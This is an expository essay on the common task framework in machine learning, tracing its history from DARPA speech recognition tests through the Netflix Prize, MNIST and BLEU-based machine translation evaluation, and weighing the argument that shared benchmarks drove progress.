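# The common task framework as a defense of benchmark-driven research

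## What the common task framework is and the argument built on it

The common task framework is a way of organizing research in which many teams work on the same problem with the same data, and a neutral referee tests their submissions on data they have not seen and scores them by an agreed rule. It took shape in the 1980s in speech recognition research funded by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Researchers in machine translation, image recognition and most of machine learning later adopted it. Many researchers credit it with a large part of the progress in those fields, but they disagree about how large, and about whether it would also work in fields that have no agreed definition of a good result.

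In speech recognition, for example, a team runs its program on recordings from a *held-out test set*, which is used only for scoring, never for training. Each recording has a *ground truth*, or correct answer, which in this case is a transcript that a person typed. The *metric*, the rule that turns the program's output into a score, counts the words the program got wrong. A fixed task, dataset and metric together make a *benchmark*, with or without a referee. *Hill climbing* means trying many small changes to a program and keeping the ones that raise its score.

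### Donoho's definition and DARPA's practice

The usual definition comes from David Donoho's *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), an essay in which the Stanford statistician told his own profession what it had missed. An instance of the framework has three ingredients:

- a public training dataset, which gives for each observation a list of measurements and a class label, the category that the observation belongs to;
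- a set of enrolled competitors, who all try to infer from those data a rule for predicting the label;
- a scoring referee, who runs each submitted rule on test data that the competitors cannot see and reports its accuracy automatically.

Donoho clearly means this description to cover more than sorting things into categories, though that is all it covers if read literally. His own examples include machine translation, where the output is a sentence, and information retrieval, where it is a set of documents. The framework is better understood as a template that each benchmark fills in with its own data and metric. *I-CARE* (Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas, 2026), a study of how to make image generators forget things, describes it this way.

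Charles Wayne, who started a speech recognition program at DARPA in 1986, required more than Donoho's list contains. His program worked out the task with the researchers who would take the test. It released the scoring software at the start, so that teams could score themselves on practice data as often as they liked. It also required teams to tell one another how their systems worked. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) reports that automatic scoring let researchers who had been getting results twice a year evaluate an experiment every hour.

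A contest can meet Donoho's definition without any of the features Wayne added. This matters for the argument because some of the benefits that defenders claim, above all the quick spread of good ideas between laboratories, plausibly come from Wayne's rule that teams disclose their methods. Scoring by a referee would not produce those benefits if teams kept their methods secret.

### Cases at the edge

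Since 2004, the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI) has gathered brain scans, laboratory measurements and memory tests from volunteers and shared them with researchers who apply. It is a famous example of open data but not a common task, because it has only the first of Donoho's three ingredients, a shared dataset. ADNI doesn't set a question or a metric. One group may use the scans to predict who will develop dementia and another to trace how the brain shrinks with age, and no one can rank their results against each other. An organizer has to turn such a collection into a common task, as the organizers of the TADPOLE Challenge did in 2017. They had teams forecast later diagnoses and other measures for ADNI participants, then scored the forecasts on data collected afterwards.

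The Netflix Prize had all of them. In 2006 Netflix, then a company that mailed DVDs to its customers, released about 100 million ratings, from one to five stars, that some 480,000 people had given to some 18,000 films. *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012) describes the resulting table of customers and films as about 99 percent empty. The task was to predict ratings that Netflix had held back, and a million dollars awaited the first team to do so ten percent better than Cinematch, the company's own program. The metric was the root mean squared error:

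$$\mathrm{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat r_i-r_i)^2}$$

Here n is the number of ratings, r̂ᵢ is the predicted rating and rᵢ is the rating the customer gave. Squaring the errors gives large ones more weight. Two predictions that are each one star off give an error of 1, while a perfect prediction and one that is two stars off give 1.41.

Netflix, as the referee, divided the withheld ratings into a quiz set and a test set. *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*, a participant's account, explains that the company posted each team's quiz-set error on a public leaderboard, while only Netflix knew the test-set errors, which would decide the prize. A team could therefore climb the leaderboard by trial and error, but it could not tune its entry to the test set. The teams improved on Cinematch by more than 8.5 percent in the first 18 months. The remaining point and a half took more than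 another year, and the winners finished in 2009 with a test error of 0.8567, just below the 0.8572 that the prize required.

Netflix never used the winning entry, but it did use two algorithms from an earlier stage of the contest. A blend of the two had an error of 0.88. Netflix's engineers had to rework them to handle more than 5 billion ratings instead of 100 million, and to take in new ratings as customers added them. According to engineers quoted in Techdirt's *Why Netflix Never Implemented The Algorithm That Won The Netflix $1 Million*, the extra accuracy of later methods did not justify the work of installing them. Netflix's business had also moved from DVDs to streaming, and predicting star ratings had become less important.

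It is too harsh to call the contest a failure, as people often do. Cinematch's error was about 0.95, so the two algorithms that Netflix adopted had already delivered roughly three quarters of the improvement that the winners reached. Most of the gain was useful to the company, though the last and hardest part was not. Donoho's definition is about how researchers compete, so a contest can meet it in full even when its final scores have stopped mattering to the sponsor.

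MNIST, a 1990s collection of small images of handwritten digits, meets only part of Donoho's definition of the framework. It has a training set, a test set of 10,000 images, and an obvious metric, the share of digits that a program names correctly. But it lacks the referee that the definition requires. Anyone can download the test images with their answers, and teams score themselves and publish the result. Only self-restraint stops a researcher from trying fifty versions of a program on the test set and reporting the best.

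Much of what people call benchmark-driven research resembles MNIST in having no referee. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists a benchmark's components as a learning problem, a dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a metric, and a public leaderboard, but does not include a referee. A defender who cites DARPA's refereed programs to justify a leaderboard of self-reported scores must therefore also argue that the missing referee does little harm.

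### Who named it

The literature is inconsistent about who used the name "common task framework". The linguist Mark Liberman's *Fred Jelinek*, a 2010 obituary of the speech researcher who led IBM's work in the field from 1972, describes how Jelinek's group compared algorithms on stable training and test sets with a fixed, automatic metric. Wayne then brought this approach to DARPA, where research groups competed as well as algorithms. Liberman calls DARPA's approach the "common task method". Donoho writes that Liberman called it the Common Task Framework, and the paper by Raji and colleagues says that Jelinek himself used that name. Both draw on the obituary, but the word "framework" does not appear in it.

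Liberman (2016), in *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science*, says that DARPA "invented" the arrangement. He has kept to his own wording, and AAAI, the main American association for artificial intelligence, previewed an article he later wrote with Wayne under the name "DARPA's Common Task Method". It seems fairest to credit Jelinek with the practice, Wayne with the institution, Liberman with the term "common task", and Donoho with popularizing "framework".

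None of them mentions an earlier precursor, Bill Highleyman, who wrote a doctoral thesis on recognizing handwritten characters in 1959 while working at Bell Telephone Laboratories. Freiesleben and Zezulka credit him with many of the framework's principles and add that he mailed his dataset to other researchers. The computer scientist Benjamin Recht calls it the first benchmark dataset in machine learning and notes that Highleyman already separated training data from test data. But his project had no referee and no enrolled competitors. Highleyman considered it a failure because the computers of 1959 were not powerful enough, and he left the field. His case suggests that good data and a sound test accomplish little without enough computing power.

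### The argument in five premises

Donoho's claim for the framework is a strong one. He calls its combination with a "predictive" culture, in which researchers judge a model by how well it predicts and stay silent about the mechanism behind the data, the "secret sauce" of machine learning. The fields where machine learning has succeeded, he writes, are essentially the fields that have applied the framework systematically. He was addressing statisticians, who in his view had ignored the idea almost completely, and the essay has the emphasis of a rebuke. It offers a list of successes and an explanation for them. To see what the explanation depends on, it helps to take the defense apart:

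1. A shared task coordinates researchers.
2. Its scores compare methods reliably.
3. Gains on the task carry over to the real aim.
4. The shared task caused the progress seen in speech recognition, machine translation and image recognition.
5. The same would hold in interpretability and robustness.

Explaining the past requires only the first four premises, but proposing a new leaderboard for interpretability also requires the fifth. One premise can also fail while another holds. Nobody disputed Netflix's scores, for example, but the company had no use for the last of the gains.

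Liberman gives the best account of how common tasks help researchers coordinate, though he has an interest in the matter because he heads the Linguistic Data Consortium, which supplies researchers with shared data. By his account, DARPA at first wanted mainly to reassure skeptics, after John Pierce of Bell Laboratories had accused speech recognition of relying on glamour and deceit. Many researchers complained that the constant tests were like being back in kindergarten. The benefits he describes came as something of a surprise. Newcomers could enter the field because the task and the resources were ready for them, and the groups came to share goals and assumptions. Small but visible gains let DARPA justify decades of stable funding before there was any product to sell. The abstract of a talk at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011) describes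 a safeguard against fraud that became "an extraordinarily effective way to foster technical communication". *Language resources, intelligence, and community* (Liberman, 2018) credits common tasks with creating research communities that crossed organizations and borders. All this is credible, but it doesn't show that the tasks were well chosen, since a field can also coordinate on a task that isn't worth the effort.

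Reliable comparison is the premise that mathematics can say most about. A benchmark score is an average over the test examples:

$$\hat R(f)=\frac{1}{|D_e|}\sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in D_e}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)$$

The metric ℓ measures how far the method's output f(xᵢ) lies from the ground truth yᵢ, and the sum runs over the test set Dₑ. Researchers want to know the expected error, which is the average over all the examples that might have come up. Freiesleben and Zezulka set out conditions that together justify inferring the expected error from the error on the test set. The test data must be independent of the method, so that nobody has trained on them. The examples must be independent draws from the same distribution that the expected error refers to, and there must be enough of them. They add that weaker versions of these conditions are sometimes sufficient, but with a wider margin of error.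 Withholding the test data helps protect the first condition. The other two depend on how the organizers collected the data, and a referee cannot fix them afterwards.

The progress that defenders describe depends on test sets large enough to distinguish small improvements from chance. Donoho reports Liberman's summary: error rates fall by a fixed percentage each year toward a floor set by the task and the quality of the data, and most of the fall comes from many small improvements. If each improvement cuts the error by one percent of its current value, about seventy will halve it. But a single cut from 20.0 to 19.8 percent is hard to detect. On a test set of 10,000 examples, chance alone moves a score near 20 percent by about 0.4 points in either direction, twice the size of the improvement. Testing both methods on the same examples reduces this uncertainty, often by a lot, because both tend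 to fail on the same hard examples.

Carry-over means that a gain on the benchmark also appears on new data, or in the use that the benchmark stands for. The first can happen without the second. For example, a program may predict the ratings of new Netflix customers as well as those in the contest, even if the company has no use for ratings. Wayne says in *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs* (1991) that the research was meant to produce components that the Department of Defense could adapt to many applications. Donoho thinks carry-over takes almost no extra work, because a winning rule has been tested and is "essentially ready for immediate deployment". He concedes in a footnote to that sentence that Netflix never implemented the winner.

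Raji and colleagues give a less flattering example. For years machine learning researchers competed on small public datasets about irises and mushrooms, yet botany and mycology seem to have gained nothing from it, as the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff complained. The score was a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters, but the researchers had not asked botanists what mattered. The paper mainly criticizes benchmarks presented as measures of a broad *construct* (the quality behind the score), such as "language understanding". Raji and colleagues accept that the framework suited speech recognition and translation, where the task was narrow and practical. They question the construct validity of the broader benchmarks, which is the degree to which a score supports conclusions about the construct.

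Donoho's evidence is weakest for the causal premise. Successes and common tasks turn up in the same fields, but that correlation has at least one explanation in which the tasks didn't cause the successes. A funder can set a common task only where someone can write down the right answers, and such problems may suit machine learning anyway. Other things also changed over the same decades. AAAI's preview of the article by Liberman and Wayne lists the common task method as one cause of DARPA's breakthroughs in language technology, along with clear technical objectives, strong multiyear funding, larger and more varied collections of data, and rapidly growing computing power. A defender can reply, as Liberman does, that the method kept the funding coming. In that case the causes are not independent, and it is a mistake to credit all the progress to any one of them.

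Researchers are already extending the framework to new fields. *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* proposes shared challenges in forecasting and control for the physical, biological and engineering sciences. Freiesleben and Zezulka point to the most celebrated case so far, protein structure prediction, where a model's results on CASP, a long-running benchmark challenge, led to a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Proteins suited the method well because laboratories can determine a protein's structure by experiment, and the organizers can withhold it until the predictions are in.

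Interpretability research, which tries to explain how a trained model produces its outputs, has no such answer sheet. Training leaves a large neural network with billions of numerical settings that no person chose, and its builders cannot tell why it gave a particular answer just by reading them. Researchers try to find out, for instance, which parts of an X-ray led a program to report pneumonia, or what a pattern of activity inside a language model represents. A common tool for the latter is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the model's internal activity as a few active features, which researchers hope will be meaningful. Unlike a referee in speech recognition, who can have the correct transcript before any program processes the recording, interpretability researchers have no correct explanation to check against unless they planted the mechanism in the network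 themselves.

Robustness means keeping good performance when inputs differ from the training data. The difference may arise by chance, as when a hospital replaces its scanner and the images change slightly, which researchers call a distribution shift. Or an adversary may create it by altering a picture so that a program misreads it while a person sees nothing odd. Here the ground truth is usually available, since a stop sign with stickers on it is still a stop sign, but there is no agreement on which inputs to test. An ordinary held-out test set comes from the same source as the training data, so it doesn't measure robustness. Adversaries make the problem harder because they can study a defense before they choose their inputs, while a test set fixed in advance contains only attacks that somebody had already thought of.

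## How shared tests coordinated speech recognition research

Speech recognition offers the best test of the first premise, that a shared task coordinates researchers, because few fields allow even a rough comparison of research with and without one. In the 1970s, American laboratories worked on speech recognition under a program that had numerical targets but no common test. Government funding then stopped for about ten years and resumed in 1986 with a common test and a neutral evaluator. Several laboratories took part in both periods. Computers had become much faster in between, however, so the comparison is far from a controlled experiment.

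### Pierce's complaint

John Pierce accused speech recognition research of glamour and deceit in "Whither Speech Recognition?", a letter published in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* in October 1969. Three years earlier, he had chaired the committee whose ALPAC report ended most American research on machine translation. Much of the letter is invective. Pierce compared speech recognition researchers to mad inventors and untrustworthy engineers. He doubted that anyone needed speech recognition, since keyboards and punched cards worked well, and he thought a machine could not transcribe speech unless it knew English about as well as a native speaker.

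Pierce's complaint about method has lasted better. He wrote that a researcher would build an elaborate system, it would do very little or fail for obscure reasons, and nobody would learn anything definite from it. He called such work "an experience, not an experiment". He put the state of the art at about 95 percent correct for small vocabularies and a few speakers, but that figure meant little outside the laboratory that produced it. If another laboratory used different words, speakers and rooms, no one could tell whether a higher score came from a better method or an easier test.

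Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, blames Pierce's criticisms for the funding gap that followed. Those criticisms can be only part of the explanation, because two years after Pierce's letter the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later renamed DARPA) began a five-year program on the kind of system he had ridiculed. Cieri, Liberman and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing*, place the gap after that program, from the mid-1970s to about 1986.

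### A target without a common test

In 1971 a study group led by Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon University set the goals for the Speech Understanding Research program. By 1976 a system should accept connected speech from many cooperative speakers in a quiet room, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and an artificial grammar. Its semantic error, the share of sentences it misunderstood, should stay below 10 percent.

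Liberman's history treats the program as a failure, after which funding stopped. But Raj Reddy, who led the speech group at Carnegie Mellon, called it one of the few cases in artificial intelligence where a five-year prediction came true on time and within budget. His group's system, Harpy, had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and looked up documents on spoken request. His paper *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, from about 1977, reported a semantic error of 5 percent, half of what the target allowed. KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, an anonymous online history, agrees that Harpy met the target, but adds that the other three systems in the final demonstration missed it.

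The program succeeded technically, at least by its own standard, so the word "failure" fits the institutional result better, since ARPA did not fund a successor. The funding gap is usually dated from 1975 to 1986, which puts its start a year before Harpy's demonstration in September 1976. Whichever date is right, the field lost its sponsor even though a laboratory had met a published target, which suggests that good numbers alone do not keep funders happy.

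A sponsor could also learn less from the number than it seems, because the target fixed the size of the vocabulary but let each contractor choose the task and the grammar, which largely determine how hard the problem is. Recognition is much easier when the grammar permits only a handful of words at each point in a sentence than when it permits hundreds. Reddy's own results show the effect of these choices. With the same 1,011-word vocabulary, Hearsay-II, the other Carnegie Mellon system, misunderstood 16 percent of sentences under a simple grammar and 26 percent under a more complex one. Its predecessor, Hearsay-I, got 45 percent of words wrong on average over a range of tasks, but only 7 percent on spoken chess moves, for which the group had trained it carefully.

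A referee might also have caught some loose reporting. Reddy's introduction credits Hearsay-II with accuracy similar to Harpy's, although Hearsay-II's semantic error with the same simple grammar was about three times as high. His group had measured Hearsay-II on about 100 utterances taken from its training data, which a program can handle well even if it does poorly on new speech. None of this suggests dishonesty, and Reddy printed all the figures a critic needs, but he was evaluating his own work without an agreed procedure.

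According to KubeDojo, Newell's study group warned in its report that without good public data nobody would be able to understand the claims laboratories made for their systems. The idea of shared data was therefore circulating at ARPA fifteen years before Charles Wayne's program, though KubeDojo found no document connecting the two.

### Wayne's restart and the word error rate

DARPA's *Speech Recognition* (1986), the proceedings of a workshop in Palo Alto that February, dates from the start of the revival. Wayne chose the National Bureau of Standards, which became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988, as referee. The Bureau built no speech recognizers for the competition and had no stake in who won. George Doddington of Texas Instruments had already run a similar test in 1981, when he compared several manufacturers' commercial recognizers on the same recordings.

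David Pallett ran the tests. According to his summary of the work for 1989, he had developed a uniform scoring procedure, written software to carry it out, and supplied test material in March and October 1987, June 1988 and February 1989. The early participants were Carnegie Mellon, the research companies BBN and SRI, and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. The first three had also worked on the program of the 1970s. Their new task, Resource Management, was to recognize sentences read aloud and worded like queries to a naval database, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. The task was scarcely more ambitious than Harpy's, but all the sites were now tested on the same sentences, and another test was always a few months away.

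The referee's main metric was the *word error rate*. A scoring program lines up the recognizer's output with the correct transcript in whatever way requires the fewest corrections, then counts three kinds of error:

$$\mathrm{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

S is the number of substitutions (a wrong word in place of the right one), D the number of deletions (a missing word), I the number of insertions (an extra word) and N the number of words in the correct transcript. Suppose someone says "the cat sat on the mat" and the program prints "the cat sat at mat". That is one substitution ("at" for "on") and one deletion (the second "the") in six words, so the word error rate is 2/6, or 33 percent.

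Because insertions count as errors too, the error rate can exceed 100 percent. A program with a rate of 90 percent may have recognized more than one word in ten correctly but also printed many words that nobody spoke.

The word error rate is a crude measure. It treats printing "at" for "on" as no less serious than dropping "not", which may reverse the meaning of a sentence. The semantic error measure used in the 1970s was closer to what users care about, but someone had to decide for each application which mistakes changed the meaning. The word error rate requires only a typed transcript, and a program can compute it in seconds with the same result in every laboratory. These advantages probably helped coordinate researchers more than a better measure would have, provided that fewer wrong words usually meant a more useful system.

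### What kept the money coming

Liberman gives several reasons why the method worked, the simplest being that funders could see progress. Church goes further and argues that no other kind of program could have won funding in America at the time. He calls the emphasis on evaluation "glamour-and-deceit-proof". A sponsor who had read Pierce no longer had to trust a demonstration staged by the researchers themselves.

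Harpy's fate shows that this explanation needs refining, because ARPA could see that success too. One difference is that once a system has met a target, the sponsor has to be persuaded to fund something else. A repeated test still leaves errors to reduce, and comparing the error rate with last year's shows how fast it is falling.

Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, describe how computational linguistics, the neighboring field that studies written language by computer, fared without such a record. Researchers promised more in each grant proposal than in the one before. When the money ran out, they declared the old problems solved and moved on to harder ones. Church and Hestness call this a pyramid system, which worked during the boom and then contributed to the bust. Church saw the consequences in 1988, while preparing a paper on labeling the words in a sentence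 as nouns, verbs and so on. Colleagues told him that this problem and all of syntax had been solved, and that he should work on something harder. He presented the paper anyway, and the audience was pleased to see a program that worked and could survive a test.

Their account is persuasive, but it comes from researchers whose approach prevailed. Church helped revive statistical methods in the field and has written with Liberman, who is also a coauthor of the paper by Cieri and colleagues. The agreement among these histories is therefore weaker evidence than their number might suggest.

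### Testing every hour

Pallett's software let teams score themselves every hour instead of waiting for the official test, and hill climbing became the usual way to work.

Automatic scoring could not have done this alone, since the recognizer has to process the recordings before a program can score the results. Reddy put Harpy's cost at about $5 per sentence, in the money of the time. One pass over a thousand test sentences would therefore have cost about $5,000, and comparing ten small changes would have cost about $50,000. KubeDojo adds that Harpy took 80 seconds to process each second of speech, so an hour of recordings would have taken more than three days. An automatic scoring program would have been of little use to Reddy's group, which could not have afforded to run the tests often.

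*Historical Development and Future Directions in Speech Recognition and Understanding*, by Baker, Deng and colleagues, makes the same point from experience. The report came out of workshops in 2006 and 2007 and reviews 35 years of work in the field. The first cause of progress it lists is cheaper computing and memory, which let researchers finish a meaningful experiment in a day or less. It then describes shared recordings and rigorous benchmark evaluations as "critical", and also credits common software tools and sustained funding. Hourly testing needed most of these things at once, because researchers used the benchmark to see whether a change had helped and faster computers to try more changes.

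### Laboratories that joined without pay

The strongest evidence that DARPA's tests coordinated research is that laboratories with no DARPA contract took part to learn what other teams had found. Each round ended in a workshop where, as Cieri and colleagues describe, the teams explained what they had changed and how much each change had helped. Others could then adopt what worked and avoid what hadn't.

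Liberman's example is TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, an evaluation of search programs that NIST has run since 1992. He reports that DARPA funded four sites and that 40 laboratories took part. Each program receives the same library of documents and the same queries, and returns the documents it identifies as relevant. No one can read the whole library in advance to find every relevant document, so judges assess documents after the programs have returned them. Church and Hestness explain that the judges assess only documents returned by at least one program.

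This arrangement gave the organizers a reason to welcome the 36 laboratories that they weren't paying. Each additional program could find relevant documents that the others had missed, which made the answer key more complete. But scorers usually count unjudged documents as irrelevant, so a later program that finds something new in the same library may lose points for it.

Speech research needed recordings and transcripts, which were expensive. In the early 1990s even the largest companies struggled to afford enough of them, and universities risked dropping out of the field. In response, DARPA helped found the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania in 1992. Members pay an annual fee and receive that year's data collections. DARPA provided the initial money on condition that the consortium become self-supporting, and by 2022 it offered more than 900 collections. The consortium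 let small laboratories train their systems on the same material as IBM, which is a large part of what Liberman means when he talks about newcomers.

The experience of researchers who lacked a common test also provides some evidence. In a 2014 talk, recorded and transcribed by Superlectures, a speaker from the French laboratory LIMSI recalled that European groups had worked on speech recognition in several languages long before, but other researchers heard little about it. The speaker thought this was because there were few common recordings or benchmark tests on which to compare results. This is one person's tentative recollection, but it fits the pattern.

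Reddy's paper helps explain why sharing mattered so much in this field. He listed 10 to 15 decisions that a speech system's designer had to make, such as how to divide the signal and how to search through possible sentences. Each decision had between 3 and 10 reasonable options, and he estimated that this allowed between a million and a hundred million possible designs. Because the best choice for one part depended on the others, researchers could not settle the decisions one at a time and could judge an idea only by putting it into a complete working system.

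Reddy's group dealt with this by building a series of systems that it expected to throw away. Dragon, its 1974 system, was more accurate than Hearsay-I but 5 to 10 times slower. The group studied why each had succeeded and combined their best features in Harpy. A common task lets many laboratories share the kind of work that Carnegie Mellon did alone. They try different designs in parallel, use comparable scores to see which did well, and borrow from those. The AAAS abstract similarly credits DARPA's evaluations with helping researchers "to explore a complex space of problems and solutions". But the borrowing depended on Wayne's rule that teams disclose their methods.

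### Why statistical methods won

Liberman's last explanation concerns the data. Real speech is ambiguous. People slur words, and many stretches of sound fit more than one sentence. A system built from handwritten rules has to decide which rule applies, and it tends to fail when several do. A statistical system weighs the possibilities against each other. The standard version looks for the sequence of words Ŵ that is most probable given the recorded sound A:

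$$\hat W=\arg\max_W\;P(A\mid W)\,P(W)$$

P(A | W) is the probability that someone saying the words W would produce that sound, and P(W) is the probability that anyone would say those words at all. If the last word of the recording could be "mat" or "map", P(A | W) may be nearly the same for both. P(W) is higher for "the cat sat on the mat", because people say it more often. The program estimates both probabilities from examples, so more data improves it without anyone writing more rules. A test on a large and varied set of recordings rewards this kind of method, while a staged demonstration might not.

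The idea came before the common task, however. James Baker's Dragon system already used such probabilities in 1974, and Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM developed the approach through the 1970s and 1980s without DARPA money. IBM's motive was mainly commercial. Jelinek (2009) recalled that the company feared its customers would one day need no more computing power, and somebody suggested that speech recognition would use a lot of it.

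Harpy kept Dragon's general structure but dropped some of its probabilities, and it was Harpy that met the target in 1976. Statistics were evidently not essential on a narrow task with an artificial grammar. Their advantage grew as the tests moved on to larger vocabularies and more natural speech, which one would expect if Liberman is right about ambiguity. IBM's researchers had meanwhile looked for a common test themselves. KubeDojo describes experiments, published in 1983, in which they ran their system on Harpy's task because Carnegie Mellon had used it to meet ARPA's specifications.

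The shared tests seem to have selected statistical methods and spread them quickly. They may have later done the same for neural networks. *The Future of Computational Linguistics* (Church and Liberman, 2021) reports a suggestion from colleagues that the field was slow to appreciate neural networks because it had no way to tell whether they were a good idea. Shared benchmarks let researchers show skeptics that an unfashionable method worked.

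### "First grade again"

Richard Schwartz of BBN, one of the original sites, complained that the constant testing was like being in "first grade again", with someone else setting the exercises and repeatedly testing him on them.

Liberman's reply is that it worked, and that the people who had objected to the official tests were soon testing themselves far more often.

Participants in the workshops that Cieri and colleagues describe helped to set the tests, because they could argue about the evaluation criteria and have them changed. This answers the complaint that researchers were told what to do. It doesn't help a researcher whose idea would need several years of work before it beat the existing systems, and who would score badly in every test until then.

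### The numbers, and what they leave out

Liberman found that none of the 34 papers at a 1983 conference used published data, while nearly all of 274 papers in 2010 did. Church and Hestness recall that papers in computational linguistics rarely had a section on evaluation in the early 1990s and rarely lacked one ten years later. This evidence shows that researchers had come to work in a common way, which is the first premise, but it doesn't show that the research had become better.

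Defenders of the common task framework usually point to error rates. The most famous come from Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers that Texas Instruments recorded in the early 1990s. Conversation is much harder to recognize than sentences read aloud, because people interrupt themselves, mumble and leave words out. By Liberman's account in 2017, the word error rate on Switchboard had fallen from about 90 percent to about 10 percent. Over 25 years, that is an average annual fall of between eight and nine percent of the previous year's rate. This is consistent with the slow, steady improvement that Donoho describes, though two endpoints can't show how steady it was.

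Some companies reported still lower error rates, within the range in which human transcribers disagree with one another. Church and Hestness warn against concluding that the machines had become as good as people. Two transcribers who differ over a mumbled word may each have a reasonable case, while a program with the same error rate may be making mistakes no person would make. Both kinds of difference count equally toward the word error rate. As a score approaches the level of human disagreement, further improvement also becomes harder to interpret, because the ground truth is itself one transcriber's opinion.

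Jack Godfrey, who led the work on Switchboard, noticed that systems did much better on the standard academic tests than on the tasks that sponsors in government and industry wanted done. Church and Hestness call this difference "Godfrey's Gap". Baker and colleagues also observed that performance could drop badly when recordings differed even slightly from the conditions in which a team had developed its system. Funding agencies responded by changing the tests to require systems that could adapt to new subject matter, or handle a language that the organizers announced only at the last moment.

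## Machine translation: scoring a quality that people have to judge

Most sentences have many good translations, and two competent people will rarely translate a page the same way, so researchers can't write down a single right answer as they could for a speech recording. This makes machine translation the closest precedent for running a common task on a poorly defined target. Its researchers relied on human judges, found them too slow for everyday use, and adopted a formula that was quick to compute as a proxy. When the formula proved misleading, they set up a second yearly contest, which scores metrics on how well they agree with human judges.

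### ALPAC and the Hansards

The 1966 report of John Pierce's Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. The committee needed a way to measure accuracy, so one member, the psychologist John Carroll, had readers rate translated Russian sentences on two scales, one for the intelligibility of the English and one for its faithfulness to the original. Many later evaluations used some version of these scales. Better methods of evaluating translations were also among the few things the committee still thought worth funding.

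After the report, even the name "machine translation" went out of fashion. Church and Liberman note that the main society for computational linguistics dropped "Machine Translation" from its title in 1968.

In *A Pendulum Swung Too Far*, Church (2011) dates the field's turn to statistics to 1988, based on other researchers' analysis of about 16,500 papers. He names two papers as the start, one of them by Peter Brown, Frederick Jelinek and colleagues at IBM. They proposed to translate French into English with the method their speech recognizers used, with a French sentence in place of the recorded sound. The program searches for an English sentence that is probable in itself and would probably have given rise to the French one.

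IBM's researchers estimated these probabilities from the Canadian Hansards, the record of parliamentary debates that Canada publishes in English and French. Professional translators had already produced millions of matching sentences for another purpose, so nobody had to pay for the training data. But scoring a translation was still a problem, because the Hansards give only one good version of each sentence, and a program that chooses different words may have done just as well.

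### Two judges and a five-point scale

DARPA began testing translation programs in the early 1990s, with human judges. In the following decade NIST ran a yearly evaluation of translation from Chinese and Arabic into English for a DARPA program called TIDES. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) describes the procedure. Two English speakers rated each translated sentence without seeing the Chinese or Arabic. They first scored its fluency, from 1 for "incomprehensible" to 5 for "flawless English". Then they saw a professional translation, called the reference, and scored adequacy, or how much of the reference's meaning the program had conveyed.

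Having people judge translations is a reasonable way to compare a few finished systems once a year, but it is too slow for a researcher who wants to test ten small changes in a morning. That way of working, known as hill climbing, had become normal in speech recognition. The word error rate used there was unsuitable for translation because it would count every legitimate change of wording or word order as a mistake.

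### How BLEU works

In 2002 Kishore Papineni and three colleagues at IBM published BLEU, short for "bilingual evaluation understudy", as a stand-in for human judges. BLEU measures how much of a program's output also appears in one or more reference translations by counting matching *n-grams*, which are runs of n consecutive words.

For each length n from 1 to 4, the scoring program computes a precision pₙ, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in a reference. It credits a repeated n-gram no more often than a single reference contains it. Without that limit, an output of "the the the the" would have perfect precision for single words. BLEU then combines the four precisions by their geometric mean and multiplies the result by a *brevity penalty*, BP:

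$$\mathrm{BLEU}=\mathrm{BP}\cdot\left(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\right)^{1/4},\qquad \mathrm{BP}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c>r\\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c\le r\end{cases}$$

Here c is the length of the output and r is the length of the reference. The penalty is necessary because precision alone favors short outputs that contain only the words most likely to match the reference.

Suppose the reference is "the cat sat on the mat" and the program outputs "the cat sat on mat". All five words match, so p₁ is 1. Of the four two-word runs, only "on mat" is missing from the reference, so p₂ is 3/4. Similarly, p₃ is 2/3 and p₄ is 1/2. The product of the four is 0.25, and its fourth root is 0.71. The output has five words and the reference has six, so the brevity penalty is e^(−0.2), or 0.82. The BLEU score is 0.82 × 0.71, or about 0.58.

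The same arithmetic on two other outputs shows how rough the measure is:

| Output | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the cat sat on mat | 1 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| the cat sat on | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| a cat was sitting on the mat | 4/7 | 2/6 | 1/5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The fragment that leaves out the mat scores higher than the version that lacks only an article, and a good translation scores zero because it shares no run of four words with the reference. Researchers normally compute BLEU over a whole test set, adding up the matches from all the sentences before calculating the precisions, so many such accidents cancel out. Using several references per sentence also helps, since they allow for different word choices.

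When Papineni's group introduced BLEU, they showed that it ranked five Chinese-to-English systems much as human judges did. NIST's yearly evaluations allowed further checks, and George Doddington, who had compared commercial speech recognizers in 1981, was among those who found that BLEU scores agreed well with human judgments. Researchers soon used BLEU to build translation systems as well as to evaluate them. In minimum error rate training, a program adjusts a system's settings to raise its BLEU score.

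### Where BLEU and the judges disagreed

Callison-Burch and colleagues argued in 2006 that a higher BLEU score was neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation. They based this partly on how many ways an output can be reordered while keeping about the same score. If an output has k words and b two-word sequences that match a reference translation, it can be cut wherever a sequence fails to match, and the pieces can be shuffled without losing any matches. This allows at least (k − b)! orderings. An 18-word sentence with 10 matching sequences has at least 8!, or 40,320, including one that begins "which will he was, when taken". For some sentences from a leading system in NIST's 2005 test, the count was above 10⁷³.

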